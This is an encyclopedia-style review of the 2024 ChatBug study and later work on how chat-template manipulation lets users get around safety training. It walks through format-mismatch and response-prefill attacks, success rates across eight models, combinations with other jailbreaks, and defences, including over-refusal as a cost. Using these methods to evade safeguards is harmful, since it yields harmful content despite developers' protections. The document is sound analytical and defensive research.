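# ChatBug: the 2024 study of chat templates as a safety weakness in language models

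## Chat templates and the paper's claim

ChatBug is a weakness in the language models behind chatbots, named in June 2024 by Fengqing Jiang, Zhangchen Xu, Luyao Niu, Bill Yuchen Lin and Radha Poovendran of the University of Washington. Developers train these models on conversations written in a fixed format, the chat template, and the models learn to refuse harmful requests in that format. Users don't have to follow it, and the researchers claimed that someone who deliberately breaks it can get answers the model would otherwise refuse to give. They reported this for all eight models they tried, and the one defence that worked well also made the model less helpful.

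A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. Most jailbreaks change the wording of the request, for instance by presenting it as fiction. ChatBug keeps the wording and changes the chat formatting around it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues argue in *ChatBug* (2025) that chat templates impose a rigid format on the model but not on the user, and the rest of the paper follows from that mismatch.

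### From a conversation to one sequence

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

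Training on a large amount of text produces a base model, which can continue any document but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further on conversations. The model accepts only a single sequence as input, so a chat template converts each conversation into one. The template places control tokens around the messages to mark where each turn begins and ends and who is speaking.

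In *Chat templates*, its documentation for a widely used software library, Hugging Face stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, just as its base model did. Templates differ from model to model. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built on the same base, one of which puts the user's messages between a pair of instruction markers while the other labels each speaker. It warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong control tokens.

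Safety training is part of this further training. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, describe it as a phase that guides a model towards responses people judge safe and towards refusing potentially harmful requests. The refusals are also written in the template, so the model has seen many harmful requests inside the usual control tokens, each followed by a refusal, and probably very few outside them. Researchers have to test whether the model still refuses such requests in an unfamiliar format.

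Jiang and colleagues write a prompt with a single user message as

x = b + r₁ + m + e + b + r₂

where the plus sign joins pieces end to end. If the user asks whether tea or coffee is better, the pieces are these:

| Symbol | Role in the template | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| b | turn start | a control token that opens the user's turn |
| r₁ | user role | a label for the user as speaker |
| m | message | "Is tea or coffee better?" |
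| e | turn end | a control token that closes the user's turn |
| b | turn start | the opening token again, now for the model's turn |
| r₂ | model role | a label for the model as speaker |

The sequence stops at r₂, when the model's turn has begun but is still empty, so the most likely continuation is a reply. Without those last two pieces, the model may behave oddly, for example by continuing the user's message instead of answering it. In an ordinary chat window, the user types only m, and the software adds the rest, which most people never see.

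Before ChatBug, safety researchers viewed chat templates fairly favourably. The templates' control tokens separate one speaker's text from another's, and researchers had proposed using them to defend against prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a model's input to override the ones it should follow. Jiang and colleagues note this use, but complain that nobody had closely examined how templates affect refusals.

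### Two ways to break the format

In a format mismatch attack the user changes or drops the control tokens and leaves the message as it was:

x′ = b′ + r₁′ + m + e′ + b′ + r₂′

The primes mark the altered pieces. In the extreme case, the user removes every control token and the model receives "Is tea or coffee better?" as bare text. The user can also substitute another model's template. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods, using two substitute templates, ChatML, which OpenAI developed, and the simpler format of an open model named Vicuna. The request remains readable in each case, but the sequence no longer looks like the ones on which the model learned to refuse. They add that many models may run without any check that the input matches the template.

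As a first demonstration, the researchers took 50 requests, removed the control tokens, and compared the probability of a harmful response with its probability under the proper template. Without the tokens, the probability was about ten billion times higher. This ratio shows the direction of the effect but not how often a model complies, because any particular string of words is very improbable to begin with. A response whose probability rises from one in a hundred billion billion to one in ten billion still almost never appears. Measuring how often a model complies requires collecting real responses and counting.

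A message overflow attack keeps every control token in its proper place and adds something after the last one:

x′ = b + r₁ + m + e + b + r₂ + s

Here s is a response prefix, a short piece of text that someone other than the model puts at the start of the space reserved for the model's reply.

The tea and coffee question shows why a few words at the start of the model's turn matter so much. On its own, a chat model will probably list the merits of both drinks without choosing one. If its turn already begins "Coffee, because", however, nearly every sensible way to finish the sentence argues for coffee. The model could still reverse course halfway through, but this is unlikely because such reversals are rare in text and the model's output follows the probabilities.

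The same thing can be put as a product. Split a reply into its opening s and the remainder t:

p(s, t | x) = p(s | x) × p(t | x, s)

For a harmful request, safety training can push the first factor, the chance of a compliant opening, close to zero. A user who supplies s removes that factor, leaving only the second, which may be high even in a model that would never have produced s by itself. In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) suggested that safety training does little to lower the second factor because its examples typically contain complete responses, not half-written replies that have already started to comply.

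Jiang and colleagues also measured this on 50 requests, supplying from zero to nine tokens of the reply, and the probability of the harmful response rose as they supplied more. Some of that rise may occur simply because, if the target is a fixed string, each token the user supplies leaves the model fewer to get right. The measurement therefore illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it.

Some interfaces openly let users write the start of a model's reply, a feature called prefill. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, documentation for the company's Claude models, recommended the technique for skipping preambles, keeping Claude in character during role play, and getting output in a strict data format by supplying its first bracket. One example asks Claude for its favourite colour and begins the answer so that Claude has to justify choosing green. Because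 a refusal is also a way to begin a reply, a prefix can replace it as easily as it replaces a preamble.

### What the attacker needs

The paper's threat model (its assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and access) is modest. The attacker must know the template, which developers often publish, but does not need the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its gradients (which show how a small change in the input would change the output).

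The attacker also needs an interface that lets a user alter the template or write the start of the reply. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machine can do both, since they compose the entire sequence. With a company's model, it depends on the service. When Jiang and colleagues did their tests, OpenAI's own interface allowed neither kind of tampering, while Anthropic's let users begin the reply. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service, where users could write out the whole prompt. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* explains that OpenAI trained that model on special tokens that separate the parts of the prompt. GPT-3.5 was therefore open to both attacks through Azure, but not through OpenAI's own interface.

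ChatBug therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the access users have to it. Vega and colleagues had already concluded that an application is protected against supplied openings, whatever model it uses, if it confines the user's text to the message. Access has also narrowed since 2024. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a maker of software for AI agents, records that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill.

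Jiang and colleagues measured the weakness by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a response counted as harmful. Their requests came from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023).

### What was new in 2024

The paper first appeared on the preprint server arXiv in June 2024. Jiang and colleagues then presented it as a poster at a workshop on safe generative AI at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference. They revised the preprint in January 2025 and published the paper in the proceedings of AAAI 2025, another of the field's main conferences.

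In the first abstract the researchers "develop" two attacks, but in the revised one they "study" them, and a new sentence attributes the success of multiple existing attacks to ChatBug. The workshop abstract already has both changes. The revised text also presents message overflow as a common explanation for the attacks in three earlier papers, by Zou, Vega and Andriushchenko and their respective colleagues. This is a fairer description of the work, although it fits some of the three papers better than others.

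It fits the work of Vega and colleagues exactly. In December 2023, six months before ChatBug, they attacked open models by supplying the start of the reply, which they called "priming attacks". They used 485 of the AdvBench requests for testing and the other 35 for preparation. On the smaller of the two Llama-2 chat models they tested, the attack raised the share of responses that an automatic classifier labelled harmful from zero to 66%, and a human reader put the share under attack at 91%. They also made the point about format, observing that earlier work assumed an attacker could not change the template text around the prompt or add text after it, and that there is no reason to assume this with an open model. In April 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Claude models by supplying the start of the reply through the prefill feature, and credited Vega and colleagues for the version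 on open models.

The attack by Zou and colleagues has the same aim as message overflow, but calling them the same attack is a stretch. The attacker controls only the user's text. A gradient-guided search finds extra characters to append to the request that make the model itself likely to open with agreement. In the notation above, the attack changes m and has no s. It raises the probability of a compliant opening, whereas message overflow makes that probability irrelevant. A page later, Jiang and colleagues themselves list Zou's attack among the jailbreaks that work on the user's message and that ChatBug can strengthen.

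Format mismatch has a better claim to novelty, since all three earlier attacks leave the control tokens unchanged. But *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, had already described the general idea behind it. That paper proposed "mismatched generalization" as one of two reasons why safety training fails: a model picks up abilities in its original training that its safety training does not cover. A request in a strange format is a natural candidate for this kind of failure. The same paper described "prefix injection", in which the user's message asks the model to begin its answer in a certain way. This is similar to message overflow but needs no special access. Jiang and colleagues' contribution was to apply the idea to the control tokens themselves, group both attacks under one heading, and test them across open and commercial models, along with some defences.

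The claim in the paper's full title, that chat templates induce the weakness, is open to question. It is reasonable for format mismatch, because without a template there would be no format to depart from. It is less clear for message overflow. Any model that continues text will tend to continue an opening that someone else wrote, and the explanation from Vega and colleagues, that safety training uses complete responses, would hold under any format. The template marks where the reply goes, and a developer could replace it with a better one and still have a model that continues such openings.

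## Attack tests on eight language models

Jiang and colleagues measured a ten-billion-fold rise when they removed the control tokens. They tracked openings of one to ten tokens. If the factor of 10¹⁰ is for the ten-token opening, the rise is less dramatic than it looks, because it averages a factor of ten per token.

Such a rise could still matter a lot. If the probability of every token went from 9% to 90%, the model would go from almost never producing the opening to producing it about 35% of the time. From a much lower starting point, the same tenfold rise would make no visible difference. The researchers also don't name the model they measured, and a few extreme requests could account for much of the average across the 50 requests.

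### The main test

For the main test the researchers sent all 520 AdvBench requests to eight models. Four were small open models with seven or eight billion weights: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3. The other four were commercial: GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus. As a baseline they sent each request directly, in the model's own template. They then tried three kinds of format mismatch:

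- removing every control token
- replacing the template with ChatML
- replacing it with Vicuna's template

and three kinds of message overflow:

- a short fixed prefix, the same for every request
- a longer prefix that agrees to the specific request (AdvBench supplies one for each)
- five prefixes per request, written by a model without safety restrictions

They scored the replies in two ways. The first was to search for stock refusal phrases and count a reply as harmful if it contained none. The second used Llama Guard 2, a version of Llama-3 trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of requests not refused, and the number after it is the percentage judged harmful.

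| Model | Direct request | Tokens removed | ChatML | Vicuna's template | Fixed prefix | Tailored prefix | Five prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | 52.3 / 37.9 | own template | 98.5 / 89.4 | 90.4 / 88.5 | 98.8 / 95.2 |
| Mistral | 24.0 / 22.9 | 65.2 / 55.6 | 12.9 / 9.0 | 10.8 / 4.6 | 89.8 / 83.8 | 64.0 / 53.9 | 96.2 / 90.4 |
| Llama-2 | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 5.6 / 3.3 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 46.0 / 36.4 | 32.5 / 20.8 | 51.0 / 31.3 |
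| Llama-3 | 1.1 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 50.0 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 92.1 / 84.2 | 98.3 / 93.5 | 100.0 / 94.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 / 6.3 | 86.5 / 76.9 | own template | 86.2 / 77.7 | 51.7 / 51.0 | 30.2 / 58.1 | 65.2 / 66.0 |
| Gemini | 10.2 / 2.1 | not possible | not possible | not possible | 70.2 / 83.5 | 69.2 / 83.1 | 95.0 / 91.0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.2 / 0.0 | not possible | not possible | not possible | 33.5 / 8.5 | 86.9 / 83.1 | 90.6 / 80.0 |
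| Claude 3 | 0.4 / 0.0 | not possible | not possible | not possible | 56.0 / 24.2 | 22.5 / 11.0 | 68.3 / 48.1 |

For every model, at least one attack worked on a large share of requests. Llama-2 was the most resistant, but more than a third of its replies were judged harmful when they began with the fixed prefix.

How well a model refused direct requests was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attack. Llama-2, Llama-3 and both Claude models gave no harmful replies to direct requests, according to Llama Guard 2. With the fixed prefix, the share of harmful replies from these four models ranged from 8.5% to 84.2%, and Llama-3 did much worse than the older Llama-2.

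A longer prefix did not always make the attack more effective. Replacing the fixed prefix with the longer, tailored one raised the share of responses judged harmful from 8.5% to 83.1% for Claude 2.1, but lowered it from 24.2% to 11.0% for Claude 3 and from 83.8% to 53.9% for Mistral. The measurement on 50 requests would have suggested an increase for every model, because the probability of the harmful reply rose with each token supplied.

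### Why the two scores disagree

The largest gap in the table is for Vicuna without control tokens, where 90.6% of replies (about 471) contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard 2 classified 40.4% (about 210) as harmful. At least 261 replies, half of the total, therefore contained no refusal phrase and were not classified as harmful.

The text search counts any response that isn't a recognised refusal as a successful attack, even if it is nonsense. Removing the control tokens is likely to produce nonsense, because the model may continue the request instead of answering it.

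Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) found the reverse effect in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They altered the internal activity of a small Llama model, expecting it to comply with more harmful requests, but its measured compliance fell from 35% to 20%. Their automatic judge scored incoherent text as not complying, and nine of the model's 40 outputs were repetitive or off-topic, up from one, so the drop did not reflect a safer model. The judged-harmful score is therefore the better guide for format mismatch. Using it cuts the result for Vicuna by more than half, but the results for Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 are still 50.0% and 76.9%.

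In some tests, the share of replies classified as harmful was higher than the share of requests the model failed to refuse. With tailored prefixes, GPT-3.5 failed to refuse 30.2% of requests, yet Llama Guard 2 classified 58.1% of its replies as harmful. At least a quarter of the replies must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and still been classified as harmful. Perhaps the model continued from the prefix for a while before it refused, or the classifier counted the supplied prefix as part of the reply. Jiang and colleagues don't discuss these cases, so the GPT-3.5 overflow results deserve some caution.

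### Five prefixes, one request

The five-prefix attack gives the best overflow result for most of the models. But it makes five attempts where the others make one, which is an advantage if a single success is enough. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. The paper defines the attack success rate as harmful responses divided by input queries, but doesn't specify whether five prefixes count as one query or five.

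The researchers very probably recorded one outcome for each of the 520 requests, rather than counting all 2,600 replies separately. If so, every published percentage should match a whole number out of 520, whereas only about half would match by chance if they had counted each reply. Fifteen of the sixteen five-prefix percentages match, the exception being Llama-3's 94.1%. The natural rule would be to count a request as a success if any of its replies succeeded. An appendix also reports that success rises steadily with the number of "shots". This fits the rule if a shot is a prefix, though the word could also refer to the examples shown to the model that wrote the prefixes.

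This hardly matters for Vicuna and Llama-3, since a single prefix already worked on most requests. It matters a good deal for Claude 3, where 48.1% of responses were judged harmful, about twice the 24.2% with the best single prefix.

### Removing a template and replacing it

Jiang and colleagues describe ChatBug as common to all eight models, but they could test format mismatch on only five of them. The interfaces for Gemini and the two Claude models didn't let users change the template, so the results for those three come entirely from message overflow. Format mismatch involves the template more plainly than message overflow does, and GPT-3.5 was the only commercial model tested with it.

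Removing the template and replacing it had very different effects on those five models. Llama-3 failed to refuse 1.1% of direct requests and 65.4% of requests without control tokens, but only 1.3% with ChatML and 1.2% with Vicuna's template. The wrong template made Mistral safer, cutting its unrefused requests from 24.0% to 12.9% or 10.8%, depending on the template. Replacement worked well as an attack only on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

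The researchers take this to mean that safety training carries over from one template to another, which seems right. They conclude from this that the "attack surface" extends across all eight models, which is odd, because an attacker has fewer options if refusals carry over to an unfamiliar template. Llama-3's software split ChatML's control tokens into ordinary text, and the model still refused. Perhaps it can refuse as long as something recognisable marks the end of the user's message and the start of the assistant's reply.

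Later measurements suggest that explanation is too simple. Budathoki and colleagues tested three small models from 2024 on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The Llama model complied with 12.2% of them with the proper template and 35.7% when they sent the bare request. The rate was still 35.4% when they used a plain layout with headings for the instruction and the response, even though that layout signals that an answer should follow. The Gemma model barely changed, going from 11.6% with the proper template to 14.5% on bare requests. The Qwen model complied more often with a damaged template than with none. Its rate rose from 17.7% to 32.1% on bare requests, and to 48.8% when the researchers removed only the labels for user and assistant.

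### Combining ChatBug with other jailbreaks

Because the two attacks don't change the user's message, an attacker can combine them with a jailbreak that does. Jiang and colleagues tried this on Llama-2, which refused the largest share of attacks overall. They used the existing jailbreaks GPTFuzzer, ArtPrompt and GCG, which is Zou and colleagues' method of appending extra characters to a request. Each cell again gives the percentage not refused and the percentage judged harmful.

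| Jailbreak | Alone | Tokens removed | Fixed prefix | Tailored prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 41.5 / 32.9 | 55.4 / 51.2 | 78.7 / 68.3 | 76.9 / 68.3 |
| GPTFuzzer | 9.0 / 7.3 | 99.2 / 83.3 | 34.4 / 24.0 | 32.1 / 41.7 |
| ArtPrompt | 73.1 / 5.8 | 100.0 / 94.0 | 100.0 / 15.8 | 61.5 / 67.7 |

GPTFuzzer alone got past Llama-2's refusals on 9.0% of requests, and removing the control tokens alone did so on 17.1%. If the two attacks worked independently and either was enough, together they would succeed on about 25%. They succeeded on 99.2%, so combining them clearly has an effect that neither has by itself. Llama Guard 2 judged 83.3% of the combined attack's replies harmful. GPTFuzzer used five prompts per request, so some of its success may come from repeated attempts, but it used the same five prompts when it succeeded on only 9.0% without the other attack.

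Used alone, ArtPrompt avoided a refusal on 73.1% of requests, but the classifier judged only 5.8% of the replies harmful, so this is another case where the text search can be a poor measure of harm. By the classifier's stricter score, all nine combinations beat the jailbreak alone, by 10 to 88 points.

The test covers only one model, Llama-2, and shows that its resistance to removed control tokens was fragile, although it looks respectable in the main table. Only 12.7% of its replies were judged harmful when the request was plain.

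### Do chat templates cause the weakness?

The paper's title says that chat templates induce ChatBug. Testing this would require two copies of one base model, trained on the same conversations and the same refusals. One copy would see them in a fixed template and the other in no template, or in many different formats. If templates cause the weakness, only the first copy should stop refusing when the format changes. All eight models that Jiang and colleagues tested had learned to chat in a template, so the results can't separate the effect of the template from that of ordinary safety training.

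The researchers ruled out unfamiliar tokens as the reason a foreign template works. They checked how the four open models split up the substitute templates and found that every piece was already in each model's vocabulary. They also pointed out that Vicuna is built on Llama-2's base model and shares its vocabulary, so vocabulary can't explain why ChatML got past Vicuna's refusals on 52.3% of requests but past the Llama-2 chat model's on 5.6%.

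The ChatBug paper's conclusion that the true vulnerability comes from chat templates doesn't follow from this comparison, because the two chat models also differ in their safety training, and Llama-2's was much stronger. If anything, the comparison suggests that more thorough safety training protects a model when the template changes.

A model can refuse harmful requests without having learned to do so in a chat template, though how often this happens varies widely between models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports a test of three base models, which had not yet been trained to chat, on 200 harmful requests sent without any jailbreak. A Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, a Llama model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. The paper suggests that developers may now filter the original training text for safety or add examples of safe behaviour to it. Further training raised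 refusals in all three models. These models are more recent than the ones in the ChatBug tests, and the base versions of those older models may well have refused less.

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found better evidence for a link with templates by looking inside the models. Their paper, *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, studied the control tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. A model processes text from left to right, so these are the first fixed tokens it reaches after the whole request. The researchers gave each of six safety-trained models, including Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal length.

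They first measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the model's processing of the current one. With harmful requests, attention tended to shift from the request to the control tokens after it. In one part of Llama-3, attention focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request, but on the label "assistant" after a harmful one.

The researchers also tested whether the control tokens affect the model's decision, which attention alone doesn't show. They ran a model on a harmful request and overwrote some of its internal values with those from a harmless one. They measured how far this moved the model towards complying, using a linear classifier that distinguished the two kinds of request with 98.7% accuracy. Overwriting values at the control tokens had a large effect, even when the researchers changed only a few attention heads (the components that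 compute attention), while doing so at the request itself had much less effect in most models. When they kept overwriting values at the control tokens as the model wrote its reply, it complied with harmful requests about as often as under three established jailbreaks, or more often.

This would explain the Llama-3 results rather well. If the model gathers evidence of harm at the tokens after the message, removing those tokens leaves it nowhere to do so, while another template supplies substitutes. But Leong and colleagues didn't test format mismatch, so the explanation remains a guess. It also explains less about message overflow, which leaves every control token in place.

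Their study shows where the decision happens in models trained with templates, but not that templates make models weak. Any model has to judge a request somewhere between the end of the request and the first word of the reply, and a model trained on some other format might do so at whatever came last before the reply. The researchers also found that a classifier trained on activity at the control tokens could still recognise harmful content while the model was writing its reply. When they used it to trigger refusals, the success rate of one jailbreak on a Gemma model fell from 94.3% to 11.9%. Information about harm is evidently present outside the template too, even if the model doesn't use it enough.

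Budathoki and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison because they varied the template during training. They used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Their experiment used three pairs of models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and about 11,000 harmless training examples. One version of each student was trained on the examples in its chat template, and another on the same examples as plain text. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-Tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) had already found that the choice of template affects how well a model keeps refusing harmful requests after ordinary further training.

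Distillation increased compliance with harmful requests much more when the training text used the chat template. On SORRY-Bench, a third set of harmful requests, the Gemma student complied with 16.0% before distillation, 19.2% after plain-text training and 51.4% after chat-template training. On HarmBench, the corresponding figures for the Qwen student were 17.7%, 17.8% and 30.8%. The researchers also compared each model's refusal direction, the average difference between its internal activity on harmful and on harmless prompts, before and after training. The cosine similarity between the two, where 1 means the direction is unchanged, was 0.97 to 0.99 after plain-text training and 0.53 to 0.75 after chat-template training.

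Part of this may be due to the test format. The researchers tested every student in the chat template, and plain-text training may have little effect on behaviour in a format it didn't use. The plain-text students also improved less at ordinary tasks. When the researchers tested the Gemma student in plain text instead, they found that plain-text training had made it less safe, raising compliance from 19.9% to 41.0%. But training in the chat template still led to higher compliance, at 71.5%, so the test format can't be the whole explanation.

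Budathoki and colleagues identify the student's template as the main cause of the damage. Their figures support this only weakly, because most of the damage occurred only when both the student and the teacher used the chat template. The Gemma student's compliance rose by 2.3 points when only the student used it, by 0.9 when only the teacher did, and by 35.3 when both did.

These experiments are evidence that templates affect safety, since harmless training in the same format as a model's refusals can badly weaken those refusals. But every student had learned to refuse before distillation began, so the experiments cover only the loss of existing safety training. They don't show whether a model that learned to refuse without a template would be harder to fool.

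## Adversarial training and its cost in helpfulness

Jiang and colleagues also tested three defences on one model, Vicuna, which they chose because the attacks had worked on it most often.

Self-Reminder adds a sentence before the conversation and another after the user's request, both telling the model to behave responsibly. SafeDecoding changes how the software picks each token, without altering the prompt. It uses a second model fine-tuned for safety to make harmful replies less likely.

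Adversarial training changes the model itself. The researchers applied both kinds of attack to 60% of the AdvBench requests, paired every result with a fixed refusal, and trained Vicuna on these pairs. They kept the other 40% for testing. They trained with LoRA, which needs less compute because it freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They trained one version for five passes over the data (epochs) and another for twenty.

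The ChatBug study used MT-Bench to measure how much the defences reduced helpfulness. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced this set of 80 multi-turn questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), with ten questions in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In the usual procedure, described in *GATEAU* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, GPT-4 grades the reply in each turn from 1 to 10 and the grades are averaged.

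As before, each cell gives the percentage of requests not refused and the percentage of replies judged harmful.

| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | SafeDecoding | Adversarial training, 5 epochs | Adversarial training, 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5.6 / 3.7 | 5.4 / 5.8 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Tokens removed | 90.6 / 40.4 | 23.3 / 16.3 | 75.4 / 55.0 | 1.3 / 2.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
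| ChatML | 52.3 / 37.9 | 3.8 / 2.7 | 5.0 / 3.3 | 35.3 / 33.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Fixed prefix | 98.5 / 89.4 | 78.8 / 63.3 | 96.2 / 90.0 | 26.3 / 23.1 | 1.9 / 1.9 |
| Tailored prefix | 90.4 / 88.5 | 70.4 / 86.2 | 56.3 / 83.7 | 5.1 / 30.8 | 5.8 / 6.4 |
| **MT-Bench score** | 6.28 | 6.07 | 5.93 | 6.15 | 6.02 |

Only twenty epochs of adversarial training kept the success rate of every attack at or below 6.4%. Five epochs lowered the MT-Bench score half as much, but the model still answered 35.3% of harmful requests formatted in ChatML.

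Self-Reminder worked fairly well against changed templates but badly against message overflow, probably because the reminder comes before the reply opening that the attacker supplies, so the model is continuing a reply that already goes against it. SafeDecoding lowered the MT-Bench score more than twenty epochs of adversarial training did, and it did little to stop the fixed-prefix attack. Anyone running Vicuna on their own machine could also delete the reminder or switch SafeDecoding off.

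The low rates after twenty epochs show that the refusals carried over to new requests, but not that they would carry over to a new kind of attack, since the researchers trained and tested on the same two kinds. The researchers don't specify which templates and prefixes went into the training data, and they didn't test the defence against the five-prefix attack.

The adversarial training results also seem to come from fewer requests than the paper describes. A 40% holdout from AdvBench would be 208 requests, but no number of requests out of 208 gives a rate that rounds to 1.3%, or to the 0.6% in the paper's appendix. Every rate in the two adversarial training columns fits 156 requests, which is 30% of AdvBench. The other columns fit the full 520 (SafeDecoding's 0.2% is one request out of 520). This doesn't change the overall result, but it means 6.4% is ten requests, and zero out of 156 is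 compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

### How much helpfulness was lost

Jiang and colleagues call the fall from 6.28 to 6.02 a significant degradation and infer a critical trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The fall is 0.26 points, or about 4%, measured on one small model with one benchmark.

ChatBug illustrates the loss of helpfulness by comparing Vicuna with two Llama-2 chat models. According to the paper, Vicuna was comparable to the 70-billion-weight model before adversarial training and worse than the 7-billion-weight one afterwards. But if a quarter of a point on MT-Bench covers a tenfold difference in size, the benchmark may be bad at telling models apart.

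In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) compared how well benchmarks separate pairs of models, using 20 highly ranked models. They counted a pair as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of the two scores didn't overlap. MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, while their own benchmark separated 87.4%, so the models were different enough to distinguish.

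Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the smallest difference that benchmarks of this type can reliably detect. For MT-Bench, with 30 questions and one judge, it was 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Vicuna's loss comes to about 0.14 on that scale. Adding questions would help only up to a point, because it wouldn't remove the disagreement between judges about which models they favour. Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench from published papers, and all were too small to detect by this standard.

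The comparison is rough because Anand used a generic scoring guide and a panel that included a deliberately weak judge, and found that MT-Bench's own grading instructions distinguish models better. The real threshold for Vicuna was therefore probably lower, but a difference of 0.26 could still easily be noise. All four defended versions scored below the undefended model, but this could also be chance because they share a single baseline. If that baseline of 6.28 was high by luck, all four would look worse.

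Some loss of helpfulness would hardly be surprising, because the correct answer to every training example in the main run was a refusal. A model trained only on refusals for twenty epochs might well start refusing harmless requests, and the researchers didn't test for this. MT-Bench would reveal it only indirectly, through a lower average score. Over the benchmark's 160 turns, eight unnecessary refusals would account for the whole 0.26-point loss if the judge gave each the lowest grade, but so would a slightly worse answer to every question.

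Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared seven defences, including latent adversarial training, which trains a model to stay safe when something disturbs its internal activity. On a small Llama model, this method cut the average harm score under attack to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model then refused 86% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, a flaw that would be missed if the defence were judged only by attack success rate.

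### Mixing in harmless examples

Jiang and colleagues report in an appendix that they tried the obvious remedy of adding ordinary questions and answers to the training data. They used harmless examples from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

| Mix | Tokens removed | ChatML | Fixed prefix | Tailored prefix | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20%", 5 epochs | 0.6 / 0.0 | 89.5 / 79.5 | 81.4 / 68.0 | 77.6 / 73.7 | 5.37 |
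| "80%", 5 epochs | 0.6 / 0.0 | 33.3 / 33.3 | 20.5 / 17.3 | 7.0 / 19.2 | 6.36 |
| "80%", 20 epochs | 0.6 / 0.6 | 28.9 / 23.0 | 73.1 / 50.6 | 65.4 / 66.0 | 5.26 |

The paper defines the percentages inconsistently. It introduces them as the share of harmless examples, but a few sentences later describes the best run as having 80% adversarial examples. The second reading fits the results better. The five-epoch "80%" run closely resembles the five-epoch run with no harmless data, as expected if most of its examples were attacks, while the "20%" run protected much less.

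These results are hard to explain as a simple trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The mix that protected best also scored highest on helpfulness, above the undefended model. The other two protected poorly and lost about a point, four times the loss in the main run. The "20%" run had one of the worst scores, even though it may have used mostly harmless data, which was meant to preserve helpfulness. Perhaps the AlpacaEval answers were worse than the ones Vicuna would have written, and the model learned to imitate them.

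There are too few runs to tell. The appendix does show that training details can change the MT-Bench score by far more than the 0.26 points on which the claimed trade-off is based. Jiang and colleagues leave the search for better settings to future work.

### Teaching a model to change course

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) published a more careful version of the idea in the same month as the ChatBug paper. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. It proposed training on replies that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal, which people would not naturally write.

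They trained the smallest Llama-2 chat model to minimise

0.2 × average of [−log p(r | x, s)] + 0.8 × average of [−log p(y | z)]

Here x is a harmful request, s is the beginning of a harmful answer, and r is a refusal. Half the time s was empty, and otherwise it had between 1 and 100 tokens. The first term is small when the model is likely to refuse even after s. In the second term, z is a harmless request and y is the original model's answer to it. This term trains the model to keep answering as it did before, and because the answers are the model's own, they don't teach it a new style.

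This targets the gap in safety training that Vega and colleagues suggested. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five tokens of a harmful answer supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40 tokens.

The measured loss in helpfulness was small. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which here compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The benchmark has about 800 questions, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, and the true loss could be zero.

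The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. Its researchers still believe that tighter constraints on the whole reply would sacrifice some of a chatbot's capabilities, according to O'Regan (2025) in *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots*, a Princeton news article. The article quotes Peter Henderson, one of the paper's leaders, calling the trade-off "a careful balancing act".

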